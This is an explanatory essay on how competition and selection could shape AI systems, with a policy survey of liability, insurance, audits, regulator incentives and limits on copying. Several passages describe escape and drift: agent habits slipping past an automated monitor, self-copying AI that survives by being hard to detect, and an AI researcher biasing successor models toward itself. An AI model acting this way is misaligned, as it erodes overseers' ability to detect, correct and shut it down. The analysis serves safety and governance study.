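According to company figures given by Raj, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. It also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. People therefore saw about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software chose which one. Nobody could read them all, so this may be a sensible use of people's time, but a habit that the monitor doesn't flag could spread through the agents' work without any person having approved it.

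Outsiders have trouble checking how far the change has gone. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competition between developers thus kept the public from seeing evidence about who, or what, is shaping the next models. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain what to make of it.

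Other companies describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The end point of the trend would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is possible but not inevitable.

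If AI did reach that point, its preferences would matter much more than a taste in advertisements. Suppose an AI researcher slightly prefers candidate models that reason as it does, and picks such a model 55 percent of the time when people would have been indifferent. One such choice has little effect, but if the choice in each generation multiplies the odds of the favoured trait by 55/45, ten generations multiply them by about seven. A human check every few generations could undo the drift if somebody knew to look for it.

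### AI that copies itself

In all of these cases, people could still decide to switch a model off. Boudry and Friederich's feral systems, which copy themselves without supervision, would remove that safeguard. Selection would then depend on whatever determines which copies survive. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution *evolvable AI*, and they warn of what selection could produce if people lost control of the systems' reproduction.

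To copy itself in this way, a system has to obtain its own weights and computers to run them on, and then keep the copies running. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of controlled tests that measure these skills separately. The best models of the time managed many of the tasks, but the institute judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves outside the laboratory. More recent models are much better at breaking into computers, so that judgement may be out of date.

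Even a model with all the skills needed to copy itself might not spread. Suppose an escaped copy starts one new copy every two months on average, and people find and delete each copy after a month. Each copy then makes half a new copy on average, and the escape produces about two copies in total, including the first, before it dies out. If people take three months to find each copy, it makes one and a half new copies on average, and the number grows. Tests of a model's skills can only partly predict whether it will spread, because that depends just as much on how well the owners of computers defend them.

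If every copy of an AI system were exact, growth in numbers alone would not produce new traits. But a system that could rewrite its own instructions or fine-tune its copies would introduce variation. People would presumably delete the copies they found, so the copies that were hardest to find would leave the most successors. Asian farmers selected for hard-to-spot barnyard grass in the same way, by weeding out the plants they recognised.

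### Where the competition might lead

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether evolution might eliminate most of what people value even if technology keeps improving. He imagines a distant future in which digital minds can copy themselves quickly. Play, art and conversation take time, so minds that only work could earn more, pay for more copies and eventually crowd out the rest.

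In Bostrom's other scenario, minds save effort by handing over one mental function after another to specialised programs that do it better. Each handover makes sense, but the result may be a thriving economy in which nobody is conscious. He presents these outcomes as possibilities rather than forecasts. He notes that humour or art might survive because, like a peacock's tail, they are signals of ability that are hard to fake, but he doubts that this can be relied on. He thinks lasting protection would require enough global coordination to control evolution.

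Ten years later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named the problem after Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes competitions in which anyone can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Once one competitor does this, the others have to follow or drop out, and they all end up in the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up.

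Alexander lists four restraints on this process to explain why the world still contains many nice things. Competitors sometimes have more resources than they need. Physical limits sometimes constrain them, as when a slave owner must let his slaves sleep. Competitors can also coordinate, for example through governments. And some competitions are for people's approval, so a company wins by pleasing customers and a politician by pleasing voters.

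The last restraint would disappear if people's choices stopped mattering. AI would also greatly weaken the physical limits on competition, because an AI worker never sleeps and can be copied in a minute. Some limits would remain, since AI systems still need electricity and chips, but these protect AI systems rather than people.

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could compete with values that favour only expansion. He compares those who hold such expansionist values to locusts. The worry applies even if everyone has a perfectly obedient AI, because the people who tell theirs to put growth above everything else might end up with most of the resources.

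These arguments share a weakness, because they describe what competition would do if it went on long enough without interruption. Animals have been competing for more than 500 million years, and the young of many species still play, apparently because play is useful. Bostrom's minds would evolve faster and could redesign themselves, so the animal example is only limited reassurance, but it is hard to know in advance which of the things people value would be wasteful for a competitor.

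### Owners without jobs

People could lose their jobs and still own the companies. At present, AI systems can't legally own property, and the profits of even a fully automated company belong to its shareholders. If shareholders spend their dividends, AI systems have to compete to supply what shareholders want, and *s* in the toy model stays high. An AI manager that stopped paying dividends would lose its position, as a human manager would.

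Share ownership is a good reason to doubt that losing wages must mean losing influence. But most people own few shares, so it protects human interests unevenly, and it relies on courts and governments to enforce owners' claims. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that states face pressures of their own, and that some AI systems may come to own themselves in practice, whatever their legal status.

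Competition between owners matters as well. An owner who spends half her profits builds wealth more slowly than one who reinvests everything. Eventually, the largest fortunes belong to the owners who consume least, and their AI systems mostly buy equipment for making more equipment. People would still legally own everything, but human wants would have little effect on what the economy produced.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

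Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that people could hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth and still become much richer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen and call it *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but lose their influence. They distinguish it from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people can no longer afford what they need. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence on the states around them.

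Suppose people start with all of the economy's income, and the economy grows by 10 percent a year while their share shrinks by 5 percent a year. After 50 years their share is down to about 8 percent, but their income is nine times what it was. Most people would probably accept that trade, and anyone who objected would have to say what the lost influence was worth.

The calculation assumes that prices stay the same. AI can make many things cheaper, but it can't make more land. If the supply of land is fixed and land keeps a constant share of all spending, its price grows as fast as the economy, by a factor of about 117 over the 50 years. People who had spent a fifth of their income on land and its produce would need more than 23 times their original income to buy the same amount. With nine times their original income, they could afford less than two fifths of it, even if they bought nothing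 else. This is roughly how Kulveit and colleagues think a rich economy could leave people short of necessities.

The result is different if people own the land, because they then receive the rising rents. So Barnett's point holds best for people who own things that AI systems will pay for and that nobody can make more of, and least for people whose only asset is their labour. This second group would also have the most to lose if they were outvoted or if voting came to matter less.

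### What it costs to care about people

AI systems may also keep serving people because they value people, whatever their customers want. Such systems would have to compete with indifferent ones, and whether they could survive depends on how the competitive disadvantage of caring about people grows.

In another made-up example, two lines of AI systems each start with 100 units of resources, which grow by 10 percent a year. The indifferent line reinvests everything, while the caring line spends 1 unit a year on people. That unit becomes a shrinking share of the caring line's resources as they grow, so the line never drops below 90 percent of its rival's size. If it instead spends 1 percent of its resources on people every year, it keeps falling further behind, to half its rival's size after about 76 years and about 1 percent after 500.

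AI systems that guarantee people a fixed standard of living could therefore survive competition, while those that give people a constant share of growing wealth could slowly be displaced. Even the fixed guarantee might fail if it cost a lot at the start. At 10 units a year, the caring line would spend all of its growth and stay at 100 forever. Rising land prices could have the same effect later.

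A patient line could avoid this disadvantage by matching its rival's every move now and spending its wealth on people later. But people need to eat in the meantime, so it can't put off all of that spending. The line must also keep its values through many generations of successors, and checking that each new model still cares about people takes time. An indifferent line that accepts any successor that grows can skip this check, but it must still check that its successors work and won't turn against it. If caring about people can be tested as part of those same checks, it may add very little time.

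## Changing what competition rewards

An AI system that spends resources on people falls behind only if the spending earns it nothing. Laws help determine what earns a developer money, so changing them can change which systems spread. An experiment with hens shows how much changing what competition rewards can affect the outcome.

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to breed the problem out of White Leghorns. Starting in 1982, Muir housed hens with the same father together, judged each family by how long its hens lived and how many eggs they laid, and kept or rejected the family as a whole.

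The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of that improvement came by the third generation. Yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen, mainly because the hens lived longer.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, explain why choosing the best individual hens can fail. A hen's genes affect her own survival and that of the hens around her. In a cage of *n* hens, her total effect is

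**effect on herself + (*n* − 1) × effect on each cage mate**

Suppose a bully in a cage of nine hens gains 40 days of life by bullying and takes 10 days from each of the other eight, so the cage loses 40 days overall. A breeder who keeps the longest-lived hens will keep her, and the next generation will contain more bullies. But if all nine hens are bullies, each gains 40 days and loses 80, so a breeder who compares whole cages will reject them.

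Muir changed the hens' behaviour without selecting on it directly. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) report that after seven generations the selected hens fought less in 12-hen cages than unselected hens did. But the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males in paired contests. Selection had made the hens easier to keep together without making the whole line gentle.

Later results were less dramatic. Ellen and colleagues found that, under commercial conditions, hens bred for their relatives' survival outlived unselected hens by 13 and 19 days in two generations but died 12 days sooner in another. The method works best when animals live with their relatives. In one experiment with quail, selection raised body weight ten times as fast when the birds lived in family groups as when they lived with strangers. A family whose members bully each other suffers for it, but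 an AI developer may never suffer from the harm its models do to strangers unless a law makes it.

### Liability and insurance

Liability can create that connection by making strangers' losses a cost to the developer, much as Muir's method counted a hen's effect on her cage mates in her family's record. A court doesn't need to know in advance how an AI system might cause harm, just as Muir didn't need to count pecks. But liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay.

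Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own average loss is $20 million. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save other people $500 million a year but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer won't take it.

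Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. If the premium matched the risk, the precaution would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, and the developer would gain by being careful. This works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charges them all the same, precautions don't lower anyone's premium.

The insurer must also be able to pay $100 billion, and a fault in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. The insurer would probably cap its payments, which would leave the developer little reason to prevent damage above the cap. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare disasters.

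### Audits and who pays for them

Insurers, courts and buyers need to know about faults they can't see themselves. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028.

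Developers of the most powerful models will then have to hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The act also requires them to publish a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audits with earlier laws in California and New York, which rely mainly on developers' own disclosures.

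Illinois's fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At OpenAI's reported revenue of nearly $70 billion a year, the company takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, that would be about $2.1 billion, or 700 times the Illinois maximum. In Illinois, a bad audit may harm a developer more than the fine if customers or insurers react to it.

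Audits can also create a new proxy. Each developer in Illinois writes its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little can comply more easily. A detailed state standard would prevent this, but developers would then work towards whatever it measured. They might end up like Muir's line, which fought less in the cages where he selected it but not in all other settings.

Auditors also compete for clients. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that companies pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms. If developers choose their auditors, a lenient auditor may win more clients than a strict one, and leniency would then spread among auditors as flattery does among chatbots. The paper gives its highest grade of independence to auditors who have an enforceable right of access and are appointed and paid by someone other than the company they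 audit.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, and SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law. A registry can keep out the worst auditors, but if developers may pick anyone on it, they can still pick the most lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends further safeguards used in finance, such as a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling that company other services.

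An honest auditor can still miss the same faults as the developer, especially if it relies on AI built on the same model. Its audit then adds little to the developer's own testing.

### Keeping regulators honest

One proposal is a *regulatory market*, in which private regulators compete for AI companies as clients. The government sets safety targets, and each company must hire a licensed regulator to show that it meets them. Competition might encourage the regulators to find better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour, but it might also encourage them to do as little as possible.

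*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay such regulators. In the model, only careful regulators spend money on good tests, and AI companies see whether their regulator is careful before deciding how safely to behave. The government could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or pay every regulator except those it finds have missed unsafe behaviour.

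The next table assumes that good tests cost 1 unit per company, the government pays 3, and companies behave safely only under a careful regulator.

| Payment rule | Careful regulator's profit | Careless regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment unless the regulator missed something | 2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful regulator deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and can't recover the cost of its tests. The second rule, which Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, pays for deterrence. But the zero in its last column is right only if the government discovers every failure. If it discovers only a share *q* of them, a careless regulator makes 3 × (1 − *q*) on average. Being careful then pays better only if *q* is more than one third, so the government still needs its own inspectors.

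Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, show why harsher penalties can't replace good regulators. Their model has users, developers and regulators, and people in each group copy whoever is doing better. A developer's gain from following the rules is

***u* × *x* × *z* − *c***

where *u* is the penalty for breaking them, *x* is the share of users who trust AI enough to use it, *z* is the share of regulators who do their job, and *c* is the cost of compliance. If *z* is zero, no penalty is large enough. In the basic version of the model *z* does fall towards zero, because enforcing the rules costs a regulator money and brings in nothing extra.

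Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps somewhat, but like the bounty, the reward dwindles as developers become safer. Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users can see each regulator's record and avoid AI systems whose regulator has a bad one. Regulators in the model are paid only when people use AI, so a bad record costs them income. This works as long as enforcement isn't too expensive.

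It also requires users to look at the record. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) examines whether journalists could supply the information by investigating developers. Users would still have to act on it, and most of them probably couldn't name the regulator of the chatbot they use.

### Penalties and rewards in a race

A legal minimum standard can stop a race in which each developer skips precautions because the others do. If every developer has to take the same precaution, none falls behind its competitors by taking it. But a standard that is too strict can stop developers from taking worthwhile risks.

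*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this trade-off in a race between two developers. A developer that skips precautions works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. If the prize is large, both developers do better by being careful when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent when *s* is 1.5.

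Careful developers may still disappear at higher risks. A careful developer shares the prize with a careful rival but gets nothing against a careless one. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and shares it with a careless one. If careful and careless rivals are equally common, the careless developer wins three times as much on average, and wins it *s* times as fast. Being careful is then an advantage only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent in this example. The range between 33 and 78 percent is a dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off careful but learn from one another to be careless.

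Han and colleagues then let careful developers penalise careless rivals by slowing them down, or reward careful ones by speeding them up. Doing either also slows the developer that does it. Penalties reduced carelessness in the dilemma zone and usually worked better there than rewards. But when the risk was below 33 percent, penalties that slowed the rival a lot and the developer imposing them only a little also suppressed risk-taking that would have left the developers better off, which rewards did not do. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties are better once it is clearly high.

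The result depends on who bears the damage. In the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, so "harmless" innovation means innovation that pays off for developers. Suppose each disaster also does outsiders damage worth nine times the prize. By the same arithmetic, society should then prefer careful development whenever the risk is above 3.3 percent, rather than 33 percent, and much of what looks like over-regulation in the model would be justified.

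The later paper *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a way to avoid penalising developers where the risk is low. Developers can promise one another to be careful, and only those that break the promise are penalised. A developer that refuses to promise is free to take risks, but developers willing to promise will then also take risks when competing with it. In the model, this arrangement made development safer in the dilemma zone without discouraging useful risks elsewhere.

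The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains promises but no penalty for breaking them. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump calls it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the 2021 model, the penalty is meant to deter developers who would promise to be careful and then cheat. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation, which may be enough to deter breaches that outsiders can see.

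Developers can also try to escape binding rules by moving. That is hard if the rules depend on where a company does business. California, New York and Illinois now have very similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers will want to operate in all three states. A company could more easily move research that it never sells.

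Lobbying may be cheaper than complying, since a company that delays a rule for a year saves a year's compliance costs. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Lobbying may not have caused the delay, but a developer that had already paid to comply gained little from being early.

### Easier switching and more varied providers

Audits and standards are meant to remove bad systems directly. Governments can also make it easier for users to leave bad systems, for example by requiring companies to let users take their chat history and saved preferences to a rival.

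In the earlier example of the two drug makers, competition with free switching pushed both models towards honest advice, which was worth 1 to the doctor. Suppose she now loses the equivalent of 0.2 by moving to another assistant. Provider A can then recommend its own drug in two fifths of the cases where the other drug is better. She still gets 0.8, so she has no reason to switch, and Provider A gets 1.04 instead of the 1 it would get from honest advice. A rule that cut her loss from switching to 0.05 would limit the wrong recommendations to a tenth of those cases.

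Easier switching gives users' choices more influence. This helps users if they leave biased assistants for honest ones, but it speeds up the spread of flattery if they leave frank assistants for flattering ones. Easier switching is therefore most useful together with audits or trials that help people judge what they are switching to.

Switching providers also does little about a bias they all share. To avoid it, users need a provider with different interests, such as a public body or a company that earns nothing from what its rivals promote. Competition authorities could block mergers that would remove such a provider, and governments could buy from several suppliers. Counting companies isn't enough, since ten assistants built on one model may all give the same bad advice. More independent developers can also make the race between them more dangerous, so a policy that improves advice may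 increase the need for a minimum standard.

### Limits on copying

All of these tools depend on people still being able to decide which AI systems to keep. A system that copies itself without permission doesn't need customers and can't pay a fine. Laws could instead require developers to guard their models' weights, and require companies that rent out computers to identify their users and shut down unauthorised copies.

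Weak enforcement of fines and liability still prevents some harm, but weak enforcement of these rules may achieve very little. An escaped system dies out only if each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before somebody deletes it, so cutting that average from 1.5 to 1.1 only slows the spread.

The Illinois act touches on this problem by requiring safety frameworks to cover cybersecurity and the risks of developers' internal use of their models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But one state can't inspect computers worldwide, and no law can recall a model once people everywhere have downloaded its weights. Limits on copying therefore have to work before a model is released or escapes, when governments have the least evidence that the limits are necessary.

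### Rules that favour the largest companies

Heavy regulation is harder on start-ups and can leave a few big companies in control of a market, a drawback that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues mention but don't include in their model. Much of the cost of an audit, for example, doesn't depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but less than a hundredth of 1 percent of OpenAI's. Established developers could therefore support strict rules sincerely and still gain from them.

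Illinois avoids part of this problem by requiring audits only above its revenue threshold. That protects small rivals, whose competition helps users, but a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but the cost of an audit might put it out of business. A government could protect both safety and competition by paying for small developers' audits. It could then also choose the auditor, who would gain nothing by being lenient with the company.
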